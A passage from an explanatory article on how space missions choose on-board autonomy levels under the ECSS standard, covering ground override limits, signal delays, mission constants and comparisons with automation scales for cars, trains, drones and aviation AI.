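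The timer worked as designed, and the loss of contact followed a restart that the spacecraft didn't need. If the timer had been adjustable, the engineers could have chosen before the passage to set it to four months, then returned it to three days afterwards. They would have risked leaving a real receiver fault on the first day untreated for four months.

### Where the ground's authority stops

The 2025 text prohibits interrupting a transition to safe mode, including by ordinary commands from the ground, because a half-finished transition could leave the solar panels turned away from the Sun or the antenna away from the Earth. Controllers can still use high-priority commands as a last resort.

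The controllers may also disable entry into safe mode in advance, but ECSS calls this a "critical last-resort activity". The spacecraft must guard against an accidental command to do this and always show the setting in its regular telemetry. These requirements are stricter than those for other functions, which the ground can disable at any time.

No telecommand may lead to a permanent loss of the spacecraft's ability to receive telecommands. This limit also applies to control procedures and planners, since they use the same commands. At least two receivers, connected to different antennas, must be on throughout the mission. The standard also requires that the ground be able to deactivate the spacecraft completely at the end of the mission.

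### Overriding from a distance

A right to override is useful only if the command arrives in time. Once the spacecraft starts an action, the controllers first have to wait for a contact (*w*). The telemetry then takes one signal delay to reach them (*d*), they need time to decide (*r*), and their command takes another signal delay to get back. They can stop the action only if it is still reversible after

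*w* + 2*d* + *r*.

With the 30 seconds that the harbour satellite's controllers need to react, the results are:

| Situation | Shortest time to intervene |
|---|---|
| Harbour satellite, in contact | 30 seconds |
| Harbour satellite at 10:04, next contact at 10:40 | 36.5 minutes |
| Probe at Mars, in contact, longest signal delay | 44.5 minutes |
| Probe at the start of a 20-day conjunction | More than 20 days |

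A satellite a few hundred kilometres up can thus be almost as far out of its controllers' reach as one at Mars. Controllers of either can stop a slow drift from the planned orbit, but they can't stop the camera from recording the wrong site, which takes 20 seconds, or a pyrotechnic device from firing, which takes a fraction of a second.

ECSS allows for this by forbidding designs that need the ground to react quickly. Each mission sets a minimum ground response time in hours, one for critical phases and another for the rest. The spacecraft must never need a faster response than that, even after a failure. ISO's 2002 draft gave one minute as the typical value for anomalies. Under the ECSS rule, the ground can intervene to correct what an autonomous function has done, but the spacecraft's safety can't depend on that intervention.

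Controllers can still exercise their authority before a gap in contact. A spacecraft that uses spinning wheels to turn has to slow them from time to time, often by firing its thrusters, which can spoil an observation. ECSS lets the software do this automatically only "if authorised by ground". Controllers can slow the wheels before the gap, then disable the automatic function until the observation is over. They can't react to events during the gap, but they know the thrusters won't fire to slow the wheels.

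Sometimes controllers can send commands but can't see the result. ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* (2025) reports that ESA stopped receiving telemetry from Juice, its Jupiter-bound probe, on 16 July 2025. The probe was about 200 million kilometres away, so a command and its reply took 22 minutes. According to Universe Today's *The ESA Restores Communications with JUICE at Venus*, the team sent commands blind for almost 20 hours, hoping that one of the backup antennas would pick them up. One command finally switched on the amplifier that boosts the probe's signal.

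The amplifier had stayed off because of a timer that restarts from zero every 16 months, as Behind the Black's *Contact re-established with Jupiter probe Juice after a month* explains. If the software that switches the amplifier uses the timer just as it restarts, the amplifier stays off. ECSS already had a rule in 2008 that no on-board clock may restart from zero during a mission, although whether it applied to this timer would depend on how the project had tailored the standard. The ground restored contact because it could command a single device directly and the probe could still receive signals.

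In February 2026 one of Proba-3's two satellites, the Coronagraph, lost its orientation, drifted away from its partner and failed to enter safe mode. ESA lost contact with it for weeks before restoring the link, according to IET's *ESA regains contact with sun observing spacecraft after month long radio blackout*. During those weeks, controllers could not see what the satellite's autonomous functions were doing or switch any of them off.

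## How does a mission choose its levels?

The customer largely chooses a mission's autonomy levels, usually before any company starts building the spacecraft. The choice depends on what the mission has to deliver, how often the ground can reach the spacecraft and how long users can go without results. The customer may reconsider after seeing the supplier's design, because a function that looks simple in a concept may be expensive to build.

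### Who decides, and when

ISO's 2002 draft divides mission design into three steps. The project first identifies its constraints, such as its budget. It then develops an operations concept, which describes how the ground and the spacecraft will share the work and includes the autonomy levels for routine and contingency operations. Finally, engineers design a spacecraft that fits the constraints and the operations concept.

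ISO expects the project to select its detailed requirements during the first step, but some of them apply only at a particular autonomy level, which the project doesn't choose until the second step. ISO therefore lets the project revise both the concept and the selection of requirements during the design work.

The draft ISO 23041, on the duties of spacecraft owners, is clearer about who does what. It describes owners who do nearly everything themselves, owners who buy the spacecraft and its launch, and owners who also pay another company to fly it. In every case the owner defines the mission, sets the system requirements and develops the operations plan. Operability is one of the owner's inputs before the first project phase, and the owner writes the spacecraft's technical specifications before preparing to select a manufacturer. Bidders should therefore find the levels, or requirements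 that imply them, already in the request for bids.

Dividing the work between companies can distort the choice of level. In its standard on ground systems and operations, ECSS (2008) allows the operator and the ground segment supplier to be different organisations, and the spacecraft builder may be a third. ECSS warns in its operability standard that better operability can increase development costs but "certainly decreases operations and maintenance costs". If the builder and operator are separate companies, the builder bears the extra cost and the operator gets the saving. A builder competing on price therefore has little reason to offer E3 unless the customer asks for it and counts development and operations costs together.

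#### Is a higher level worth its price?

ISO says the project should balance mission return, risk and cost across the whole system. Suppose the harbour satellite takes ten pictures a day at E2, and cloud spoils four of them. A supplier offers a cloud sensor and the E3 procedures for choosing backup sites for an extra €3 million, and expects them to save two of the four. That would add 3,650 usable pictures over five years, at about €820 each. If the pictures sell for €2,000 each, E3 is worth buying. If they sell for €500, the customer will probably stay at E2 or ask for a cheaper sensor.

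The risk is harder to estimate because E3 procedures can undo each other's effects, and testing their combinations may take longer than the supplier expected. The customer might therefore accept E3 for the camera but keep thruster firings at E2.

ISO also gives general guidance on dividing tasks. Putting most functions on board usually reduces the cost and risk of operations, while keeping them on the ground usually reduces the cost and risk of development. Repetitive tasks often work better on board because the software has more data and no signal delay. Ground computers are more flexible because people can reach them and don't have to limit their weight or power. Control that needs a quick response has to be on board regardless of cost.

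### What the choice depends on

ECSS names three factors that the on-board autonomy functions have to take into account:

- the acceptable mission outage, meaning how long the mission can go without delivering anything
- the expected ground station coverage
- the longest period for which the ground might unexpectedly be unavailable

Coverage mainly affects the execution and data levels, because a spacecraft that is often out of contact must store its commands and results on board. Unexpected losses of contact determine how much margin to add. A satellite with a contact every 100 minutes might need three days of stored commands if a storm could disable its only ground station for that long.

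The acceptable outage mainly affects fault handling. Suppose a contract allows a television satellite to be off the air for 0.1% of the year, or about 8 hours 46 minutes. If controllers need six hours to bring it back from safe mode, a second failure in the same year breaks the contract. A satellite that can switch to a spare unit in 100 seconds could do so 315 times a year and stay within the limit.

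The ECSS list is open-ended, and ISO adds the signal delay, the required availability of mission products, losses of contact caused by the orbit, and scheduled maintenance on the ground. Maintenance is easy to overlook because it isn't a failure. If a station closes for two days each year, the spacecraft has to operate without contact for those days, although the project can choose the dates.

A project can also respond to some of these factors by automating ground operations. ESA's *Autonomy and Operation* (2018), a set of workshop slides, leaves open whether the future lies in ground automation, on-board autonomy or both. For a satellite in permanent contact, software on Earth can send the routine commands without an operator, and the spacecraft stays at E1. Ground automation is much less useful for a probe behind the Sun, because commands cannot reliably reach it.

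### Three missions compared

The levels in this table are inferences from the ECSS definitions and the factors above. Neither ECSS nor ISO prescribes levels for particular types of mission.

| | Geostationary television satellite | Low-orbit imaging satellite | Mars orbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay, one way | About 0.12 seconds | A few milliseconds | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Contact through one station | Continuous | About ten minutes at a time | Roughly half of each day, and none around conjunction |
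| Plausible execution level | E1 for most changes | E2, or E3 to avoid cloud | E2 for the daily plan, E3 for reactions to events |
| Plausible data level | D1, after tailoring | D2 | D2 |
| Plausible fault handling | Keeps working after common failures | Enters safe mode and waits for a contact | Can wait in safe mode for weeks, but keeps working while entering orbit |

A single autonomy grade couldn't describe the television satellite, which has the lowest execution level and the most demanding fault handling. Its controllers can reach it at any moment, so they can easily command each change themselves. But viewers lose their programmes as soon as it stops transmitting, and even a quick team takes longer than on-board software to find a fault.

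By contrast, controllers can't command most of the imaging satellite's pictures in real time, but if it stops for a few hours, its customers may only have to wait for a later picture. A satellite that watches for forest fires might fly in the same orbit with the same ground contacts and still need to keep working after a failure, because a late picture of a fire is much less useful.

Signal delay has limited influence on the execution level, since the low-orbit satellite has almost none and still needs stored commands. Delay matters most while the Mars orbiter is in contact. Controllers could then send every command themselves, but if they checked each result before sending the next command, each step would require up to 44 minutes of signal travel.

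### Turning the choice into numbers

A customer can test whether a spacecraft works for 30 days without contact, but not whether it is "autonomous enough". The ECSS requirements therefore contain blanks, called mission constants, for each project to fill in. The values here are invented for a Mars orbiter whose longest conjunction lasts 20 days.

| Mission constant | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
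| NOM_OPS_PER | Minimum period of nominal operations without contact | 30 days |
| SAFE_TIME | Minimum period of survival in safe mode without contact | 30 days |
| GRD_RSP_TIME_NOM | Time the ground may take to react in ordinary phases | 72 hours |
| GRD_RSP_TIME_CRIT | Time the ground may take to react in critical phases | 2 hours |
| SM_RECOVERY_TIME | Time the ground needs to return the spacecraft from safe mode to normal work | 3 days |

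#### Ten days plus the conjunction

For deep-space missions, ECSS gives the period of nominal operations as typically 10 days plus the longest solar conjunction, if there is one:

10 days + 20 days = 30 days.

For a deep-space mission, the period of nominal operations is typically 10 days plus the length of the conjunction, or 10 days if there is no conjunction. ECSS recommends at least the same total for survival in safe mode. Both figures are in notes, so they guide the customer but are not binding. The review draft (ECSS, 2024) used "is" for the nominal period, which the final text softened to "typically".

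ECSS doesn't explain the extra 10 days, but an example shows why a mission would want them. Suppose the orbiter enters safe mode five days before conjunction, and the controllers can't find the cause in time. The spacecraft has to survive those five days, the 20 days of silence and the three days the controllers then need to recover it. That makes 28 days, which leaves two days in case a ground station fails. With a limit of 20 days, the spacecraft could be lost before the controllers could contact it again.

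The 30 days then determine other parts of the design, such as the sizes of the schedule and recorder and the timer setting for missing telecommands.

The customer still has to define what work the spacecraft continues, because ECSS sets a minimum length for the period but not how much the spacecraft must do in it. An orbiter that takes one picture a week during conjunction could count as operating nominally if the operations plan allows it, and it would need a much smaller schedule.

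#### Hours for the ground to react

The reaction time is the minimum time a spacecraft must be able to wait for a response from the ground, so a longer one requires more of the spacecraft. With a 72-hour reaction time, controllers who go home at 18:00 on Friday and return at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later, can still deal with a fault that occurred just after they left. With a four-hour one, the mission needs people on call every night.

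The required reaction time also has to be physically possible. The ground can't react within one hour to a satellite whose contacts are 90 minutes apart, or within 30 minutes to a probe whose signal takes 22 minutes each way.

Even two hours can be too slow in a critical phase. For example, the engine burn to enter orbit around Mars may end before controllers receive data from its start.

### Do the requirements imply at least E2 and D2?

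ECSS doesn't require a spacecraft to reach any particular level, but a customer who adopts the 2025 requirements without tailoring gets a spacecraft with considerable autonomy. It must continue nominal operations for a set number of days without contact and have a schedule large enough for that period, which for most missions amounts to E2. The storage requirements cover both mission products and engineering telemetry, and nearly match the definition of D2.

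The same text even seems to imply some of E3. ECSS requires the ability to run on-board control procedures and to trigger an action when an on-board event occurs, and its table lists both as E3 functions. A mission doesn't have to use these functions for its daily work, however. A spacecraft could keep its event-action rules for emergencies and carry out its observations at E2.

One objection to this reading is that the detailed requirements apply only if the spacecraft has the function in question. This is a good argument against an implied E3, because the requirements about control procedures would then not apply to a mission that leaves them out. It is much weaker against E2, because a duty to continue without contact would require nothing if it applied only to spacecraft that could already do so.

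A general requirement without this condition also points towards E2. ECSS requires that the availability of the link must not constrain the spacecraft's operations, and at E1 it constrains nearly all of them. But the note below the requirement explains it more narrowly, as keeping the operation of the radio link separate from that of other equipment, so the requirement isn't enough to rule out E1.

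The implied minimum is also only a default, which the customer can avoid by deleting a clause or setting a very low number of days.

The television satellite is the hardest case. It may relay signals for a week without a command, so it can continue nominal operations without contact and still be at E1 whenever its controllers want to change something. It has no pictures to store, but the untailored text requires it to store all its engineering telemetry. That is all the data it has, so it reaches D2 almost by default. For the satellite to stay at D1, its customer has to relax the storage requirement.

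It is therefore reasonable to read the untailored text as calling for E2 and D2 when a spacecraft's daily work depends on commands and produces data. A mission can still choose E1 or D1 by tailoring the text, and any spacecraft can work at E1 temporarily, for example while engineers test a new instrument.

The single period for working alone and storing the results was a late change. The July 2024 draft still had a separate storage period. A mission that wants to work alone for ten days but store only the last three days of pictures now has to change the requirement.

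### The table that showed the cost of leaving something out

The tailoring guide that ECSS removed in 2025 was a table with a row for each requirement. In the 2008 version, each row showed which of four areas could be affected if the requirement was left out: the functions needed on the ground, spacecraft safety, degradation of the spacecraft or mission, and operational efficiency. Some rows also had a short remark.

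These rows from 2008 bear most directly on the choice of level.

| Requirement left out | Areas affected | Remark in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy suited to outages and coverage | Ground, degradation, operations | The ground has to be highly available, with substantial redundancy. |
| Continuing operations for a set period | Degradation, operations | None |
| Staying safe for a set period after a failure | Safety, degradation, operations | None |
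| A minimum reaction time for the ground | Ground, operations | The ground needs a special set-up and perhaps more staff. |
| A schedule that covers the autonomy period | Operations | The spacecraft's safety is in danger if its autonomy isn't ensured. |
| Control procedures | Degradation, operations | The autonomy may not meet the mission's goals. |
| Actions triggered by events | All four | The autonomy may not meet the mission's goals. |

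A customer could use the table to see what choosing a lower level would involve. Removing event-triggered actions takes away much of E3, and the table listed possible drawbacks in all four areas. Removing the minimum reaction time saves work on the spacecraft but requires more people on the ground.

The ECSS table was a limited guide because it marked which areas omitting a requirement could affect, but not how badly or how often, and considered each requirement separately. Omitting both the schedule and the control procedures could do more harm than their two rows suggested, because neither could make up for the loss of the other. The schedule row was also inconsistent, since its remark mentioned a danger to safety but its safety column was blank.

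ECSS gives no reason in the change log for removing the table. Updating it would have been a large job, because ECSS had changed so many requirements that it started a new database with no links to the old one.

Projects can still consult the 2008 table for requirements whose wording has stayed the same, but they have to match the requirement numbers by hand. For example, the basic requirement for control procedures was 5.8.11a in 2008 and is now 5.8.9a. For new requirements, such as the timer that reacts to a missing telecommand, projects have to work out the consequences themselves.

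### How ESA tried to match autonomy to future missions

The *AMOCT Executive Summary* reports on a study for ESA of which missions planned for after 2015 would benefit from more autonomy. It also sets out a plan for introducing new technology between 2010 and 2025. The candidates included Solar Orbiter, the ExoMars rover, several asteroid and Moon missions, and groups of telescopes flying in formation. The study selected no Earth observation missions, because each was either due to launch before 2015 or already too far into development.

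The study team first collected the autonomy needs of past and future missions and turned them into operations concepts. It grouped these by function, such as navigation, planning, fault diagnosis and data processing, and matched each concept to types of mission. It then looked for artificial intelligence techniques that could implement the concepts, and compared their maturity, cost and risk. Finally, it assigned concepts to missions that could demonstrate them.

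ESA reports that all the selected techniques had been validated only in the laboratory, but in most areas the team thought the bigger obstacle was moving them from research groups to the companies that build and operate spacecraft. The team recommended planning and scheduling as the main area for investment. It expected "high/medium" improvements in mission performance from the techniques it selected and "medium/low" improvements from those it rejected. Experts made the selection by qualitative judgement, and the summary gives no measured results, so the grades are better evidence of what specialists expected than of how much a mission would gain.

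ESA suggests that the cost of autonomy should not play a large part in the decision if the mission would be impossible without it. A Mars rover that must avoid a rock before anyone on Earth can see it is one such mission. For a conventional mission, such as the harbour satellite with its €3 million cloud sensor, the customer has to weigh the benefits of autonomy against the added development cost and complexity.

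The study is harder to use as a record of the levels missions chose. Its targets were a "LoA" (level of autonomy) of 4 on the demonstrators PROBA-IP and LISA Pathfinder from about 2015, and 5 on a Moon lander a year later. These can't be E levels, because the ECSS scale stops at E4. When ESA mentions the ECSS standard, it counts only three levels of autonomy, from pre-planned to goal-oriented operations, and leaves out E1. The plan was also largely untested, because neither PROBA-IP nor the Moon lander flew.

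In the study, ESA assumed that operators would always be able to take control, even of more autonomous spacecraft, and proposed planning software that lets people decide which goals to drop. It also suggested giving a spacecraft useful, low-risk tasks to do if a plan finished early or failed. ESA thought this would suit cautious operators better than automatic attempts to rescue the main goal. A mission could do much of this at E3, with fallback tasks that people have written in advance.

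### Different levels for different phases and functions

A mission rarely needs the same level from launch to disposal. The levels in this table are again inferences, for an imaginary Mars orbiter.

| Phase | Plausible execution level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and separation | E3, in a simple form | Separation from the rocket starts a stored sequence. |
| First tests in space | Mostly E1 | Engineers want to see the result of each step. |
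| Cruise to Mars | E2 | There is little to do and contacts can be far apart. |
| Entry into orbit | E3 | The spacecraft has to react before the ground can. |
| Scientific work | E2, with some E3 | Most observations are predictable, but dust storms aren't. |
| Solar conjunction | E2 or E3 | Nobody can send commands. |

The orbiter therefore starts at a higher level than it uses for the following weeks. ECSS requires a spacecraft to need no commands from the ground before it separates from the rocket, and to survive on its own for a set period afterwards. Even a satellite that will spend its working life at E1 must meet both requirements.

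A television satellite may also need more autonomy on the way to its orbit than once it is there. ESA lists using electric thrusters to reach geostationary orbit among the operations that would benefit from autonomy. The thrusters push so gently that the journey can take months, and controllers would have to command a long series of similar manoeuvres. Once the satellite is in place above its ground station, E1 is practical again.

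A mission can also use different levels for different functions at the same time. An orbiter might use E4 to choose which dust storms to photograph, E2 to point its antenna at Earth and E1 for any change to its orbit. The customer would then specify a level for each function, along with the commands that the E4 planner is not allowed to use.

The mission constants allow for only some of this variation. ECSS provides separate ground reaction times for critical and ordinary phases, but only one period of nominal operations for the whole mission. A customer who wants two days during the first tests and 30 days during the cruise has to add the second number by tailoring the requirements.

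## How does the ECSS scale compare with automation scales in other fields?

The E levels grade where and how commands are chosen: on the ground in real time (E1), on the ground in advance (E2), on board from responses people have written (E3), or on board from a goal (E4). Scales for cars, trains, aircraft and crewed spacecraft mostly grade other things, such as whether a person has to approve an action or who takes over when the automation fails. Engineers can therefore seldom convert a level on one of these scales into an E level, even when the descriptions sound alike.

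### Whether a person has to approve

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Such a vehicle resembles a spacecraft in some ways. It can work alone for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watches from a distance and occasionally takes over or reprograms it.

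Sheridan and Verplank graded the relationship between operator and computer in ten levels. Sheridan reworded them in a 1992 book, which is the version that Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), reproduce. In paraphrase, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one option.
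5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its software determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

E2 doesn't match any level on this list, because at E2 people make the whole decision and the computer carries it out hours later. The original 1978 wording fits better, because at its first level the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement, which describes a stored schedule fairly well.

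Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's list, approval and veto, have no ECSS equivalent. Suppose the harbour satellite has an E4 planner that finishes a plan at 09:02, while the satellite is still in contact with the ground station. One mission might require a controller to approve the plan (level 5), another might let the plan go ahead unless a controller objects by 09:09 (level 6), and a third might let the satellite start work and report afterwards (level 7). ECSS would grade all three satellites E4.

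The difference between approval and veto is much larger when the satellite is out of contact. At 10:01 the battery turns out to have more charge than expected, and the planner adds the picture of the dam. Nobody on Earth can answer until 10:40. If the satellite needs approval, it keeps the old plan and misses the dam. If it only has to allow time for a veto, no objection arrives and it takes the picture, as it would at level 7. A veto therefore protects a mission only if the satellite is in contact during the time allowed for objecting.

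A mission could implement either ground approval or a ground veto with the scheduling functions that ECSS already describes. For approval, the planner could put its commands in a sub-schedule that stays disabled until the ground enables it. For a veto, the sub-schedule would start enabled, and the ground could disable it before the first release time. The customer has to specify which one it wants, because "E4" doesn't imply either.

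A spacecraft that meets the untailored ECSS text can't reach the top of Sheridan's list, because ECSS requires the telemetry to include every autonomous action of operational significance and the ground to be able to disable each autonomous function. Even an E4 spacecraft therefore stays at about level 7. An E3 spacecraft is at about the same level, since it also acts first and reports later. The main difference between E3 and E4 is whether the spacecraft uses stored rules or a planner, and Sheridan's levels don't reflect that difference.

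This comparison treats the on-board software as "the computer" and everything on Earth as "the person", but a ground system may be highly automated too. If software on Earth sends routine commands to a satellite without an operator, the satellite is at E1 but the commanding is at Sheridan's level 7. For Perseverance's AI-planned drives, Claude proposed a route and JPL's engineers checked it before sending the commands, so the planning was close to level 5 although the drive was E2. ADE argues that assessments of a whole space system have to include the autonomy of its ground segment, which the E scale leaves out.

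### Which part of the task the software does

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another.

Suppose the harbour satellite measures cloud, turns the measurements into a map and sends the map to its controllers, who choose the next picture. It acquires and analyses information automatically, but its execution level is still E1 or E2 because the E scale covers only the last two functions, selecting an action and implementing it. Moving from E1 to E2 automates the implementation of a planned action, and moving to E4 automates the selection. E3 is in between because the software selects from actions that people have prepared.

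NASA's function-specific scale takes the same approach further. Proud and colleagues were developing flight-management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a crewed vehicle NASA was then planning. They wanted to know how autonomous each function should be, and complained that existing tests mostly compared how clever finished systems were. Their scale has eight levels for each of four functions they took from the military strategist John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act. Decide and act are the most directly relevant to the E levels.

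| Level | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People rank the options without help. | Only a person can carry out the decision. |
| 2 | People rank the options, with the computer as a tool. | A person carries it out; the computer stands by for contingencies. |
| 3 | Both rank them, and the person's ranking takes precedence. | The computer acts after a person approves. |
| 4 | Both rank them, and the computer's ranking takes precedence. | The computer acts after a fixed time for a veto. |
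| 5 | The computer ranks them and shows all results and reasons. | The time for a veto depends on the situation. |
| 6 | The computer shows a shorter list, with reasons. | The computer acts and informs the person, who can override it afterwards. |
| 7 | The computer shows a shorter list, without reasons. | As level 6, but the computer informs the person only if the context requires it. |
| 8 | The computer shows nothing. | The computer acts and allows no human interaction. |

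The "act" column fits the lower E levels rather well. An E1 spacecraft with a few stored safety commands matches level 2, where the computer stands by for contingencies. E2 is close to level 3, because the spacecraft carries out a plan that people have already approved. E3 and E4 both belong at level 6 or 7.

The "decide" column distinguishes between planners that ECSS groups together at E4. A planner that sends down every plan it considered, with reasons, is at level 5. ECSS doesn't require a planner to explain why it rejected a plan, so one at level 7 could also meet the standard. Controllers trying to work out why the satellite skipped the harbour would have the planner's reasons at level 5, but might not at level 7.

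A spacecraft that isn't at E3 or E4 can also reach level 8 briefly during the transition to safe mode, which ordinary commands can't interrupt. This includes spacecraft that operate at E1 throughout their missions.

The "observe" column is harder to use for a spacecraft that is often out of contact, because its levels depend on what the computer displays to a person. Between 09:10 and 10:40 the harbour satellite shows its controllers nothing, which suggests level 8. At 10:40 it sends its stored telemetry, and the same software now looks more like level 6. Proud and colleagues recognised part of this problem and planned to add questions about how work is divided between the ground and the vehicle. The E scale measures almost nothing except that division. A customer could sensibly use both scales, first to decide which decisions the spacecraft makes and then to decide how much of each the controllers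 see.

Their method for choosing a level also has no ECSS counterpart. For each function, designers and operators fill in a questionnaire (35 questions in the published example), which produces one limit for how much autonomy people would trust and another for how much is worth its cost. The lower limit determines the design. If a planning function scores 6 on cost and benefit but 4 on trust, the team either builds it at level 4 or runs test projects until users trust it more.

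Some of the questions would be hard to apply to an E4 planner. A function doesn't qualify for a high level if the same inputs can produce different outputs. Another criterion is whether a person who overrides the software could produce a better answer. Twenty goals allow over a million possible selections, so a controller often couldn't.

When the NASA team tried the questionnaire, functions used during ascent tended to score higher for autonomy than those for other phases, because ascent leaves so little time to react. "Decide" functions tended to score lowest. The team had not yet calibrated the scoring, so a score of 5 didn't necessarily correspond to level 5 in the table. The scores are useful for ranking functions, but not as evidence that a function should have a particular level.

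### Who takes over, and under what conditions

The levels for road vehicles come from SAE International's standard J3016, which SAE and ISO revised together in 2021. The levels grade the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
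| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system, which controls one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The SAE and ECSS scales barely overlap, so SAE's Level 4 is not equivalent to E4. SAE excludes choosing the destination and planning the trip from the driving task, while that kind of planning distinguishes E4 on the ECSS scale. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could, yet a passenger may choose every destination. The ECSS scale doesn't grade a satellite's equivalent of steering, which even an E1 satellite usually does itself. When controllers command it to turn towards the harbour, its attitude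 software reads the sensors and adjusts the spinning wheels many times during the turn.

SAE's fallback column corresponds to fault handling instead. If a sensor fails in a Level 3 car, the car prompts the person in the driving seat to take over, normally within seconds. A Level 4 car must bring itself to what SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside. That resembles a spacecraft entering safe mode, or F1 in the withdrawn ECSS scale. If the car switches to a spare sensor and continues to its destination, it behaves more like an F2 spacecraft, but SAE doesn't require this at Level 4.

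ECSS does not allow a counterpart to SAE Level 3. It forbids designs that need a quick reaction from the ground, so a designer can't make the controllers an emergency fallback. Even an E1 spacecraft, which depends on people for nearly every operation, must therefore be able to protect itself without them. Since the 2025 revision removed F1 and F2, ECSS has had no graded equivalent of SAE's fallback column, only detailed requirements.

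However, the two scales leave out similar safety functions. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that SAE's 2016 edition excluded emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance from its levels, even though both intervene in driving. A Level 0 car can therefore brake by itself, much as an E1 spacecraft can enter safe mode by itself.

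SAE also requires a manufacturer to define the conditions in which an automated feature works, which it calls the operational design domain. A feature might work only on motorways, in dry weather and below a certain speed. ECSS has no equivalent for its E levels, so E4 does not specify the lighting, terrain, battery charge or working sensors the planner depends on.

For the harbour satellite, a customer could write such a domain into the contract. The planner might operate only while the battery is above 40%, the cloud sensor is healthy and the satellite is in its normal orbit. Otherwise, the satellite would return to a schedule made on the ground, at E2. ERGO's software similarly lowered its own level after a failure, but its developers chose that behaviour and ECSS didn't prescribe it.

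ECSS is more exact than SAE about duration. Under ECSS, each mission sets how many days the spacecraft must operate without ground contact, though this requirement isn't part of the E levels. SAE's levels don't specify how long a car has to keep driving without help.

### Drones, trains and AI in aviation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coordinated the development of the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework. It rates a vehicle on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. Only the last of these resembles the E scale. Planning a drive through a rocky desert would score higher under ALFUS than planning one across an empty car park, but both could be E4.

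The urban railway standard IEC 62290 defines grades of automation from 0 to 4. At grade 0 the driver runs the train by sight. At grade 1 the driver still runs the train, but a system supervises its speed. At grade 2 the system drives between stations while a driver stays in the cab. Grade 3 replaces the driver with an attendant, and grade 4 needs no staff on board. The distinction between grades 3 and 4 can't apply to an uncrewed spacecraft. As with cars, the closest match to the ECSS scale is in fault handling, because a grade 4 railway has to detect and manage emergencies without staff on board.

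The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by its relationship with the person using it. In its 2024 concept paper, Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI cooperates and collaborates with them, and Level 3 AI decides and acts by itself. A person can override the system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. An E4 planner that uses AI would be closest to 3A, because ground controllers can disable it. During a gap in contact, though, they still have the authority to override it but no way to do so. EASA's levels don't cover planners written without AI, while ECSS grades both kinds in the same way.

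### E1 to E4 beside the other scales

These mappings are inferences from the definitions. They treat everything on Earth as the person and the spacecraft's software as the computer.

| Scale | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan's ten levels | 1 | None in the 1992 wording; 1 in that of 1978 | About 7 | About 7, or 5 or 6 if the mission adds approval or a veto |
| Parasuraman and colleagues: selecting an action | Low | Low | Intermediate | High |
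| Parasuraman and colleagues: implementing it | Low | High | High | High |
| NASA: decide | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | No clear mapping, since people ranked the options beforehand | 5 to 7 |
| NASA: act | 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 | 6 or 7 |
| SAE J3016 | No mapping | No mapping | No mapping | No mapping |
| ALFUS: independence from people only | Low | Low to medium | Medium | High |
| IEC 62290 | No mapping | No mapping | No mapping | No mapping |
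| EASA | No mapping | No mapping | No mapping | Nearest to 3A, if the planner uses AI |

### Is autonomy one quantity?

Several critics reject levels altogether. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they did little to help designers. Its main objections were that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to how people and computers work together, and that they suggest a vehicle can operate at one fixed level for a whole mission. The board recommended asking which decisions people and software should make in each phase of a mission, and what trade-offs each choice involves.

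A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods published "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'". One of the myths they reject is that autonomy has a single dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other.

ECSS avoids the worst of this problem by using separate scales. The television satellite, which keeps broadcasting after common failures but waits for its controllers to command most changes, is very self-sufficient but not at all self-directed. Under the 2008 text, ECSS could describe it as E1 and F2. The 2025 revision made ECSS less effective at avoiding the problem by removing the F levels, so the scale no longer covers the satellite's ability to survive failures.

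The complaint about fixed levels applies less to ECSS in practice than the written standard suggests, because the standard's table doesn't say whether a level applies to a spacecraft, a phase or a single function. ERGO's developers used this freedom to let controllers change the rover's level by telecommand. But a customer who writes only "E3" in a contract makes the mistake that the board described.

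#### Do the levels form a ladder?

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had written rigid levels of cockpit automation into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations, which couldn't be ranked in a simple order. So the airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

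The E levels have the same weakness. A satellite could have E3's event-action rules without E2's schedule for daily work. An E4 planner might release commands directly and never use a stored procedure. ECSS defines D2 as D1 plus the storage of all mission data, but nowhere says that E3 includes E2 or that E4 includes E3. A buyer who wants all the lower functions should therefore list them.

The levels' names can make the scale seem more precise than it is. ADE labels E3 "semi-autonomous", which suggests a halfway point, but an E3 procedure can fire the thrusters, while an E4 planner might be allowed to operate only a camera.

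### Do levels predict how people perform?

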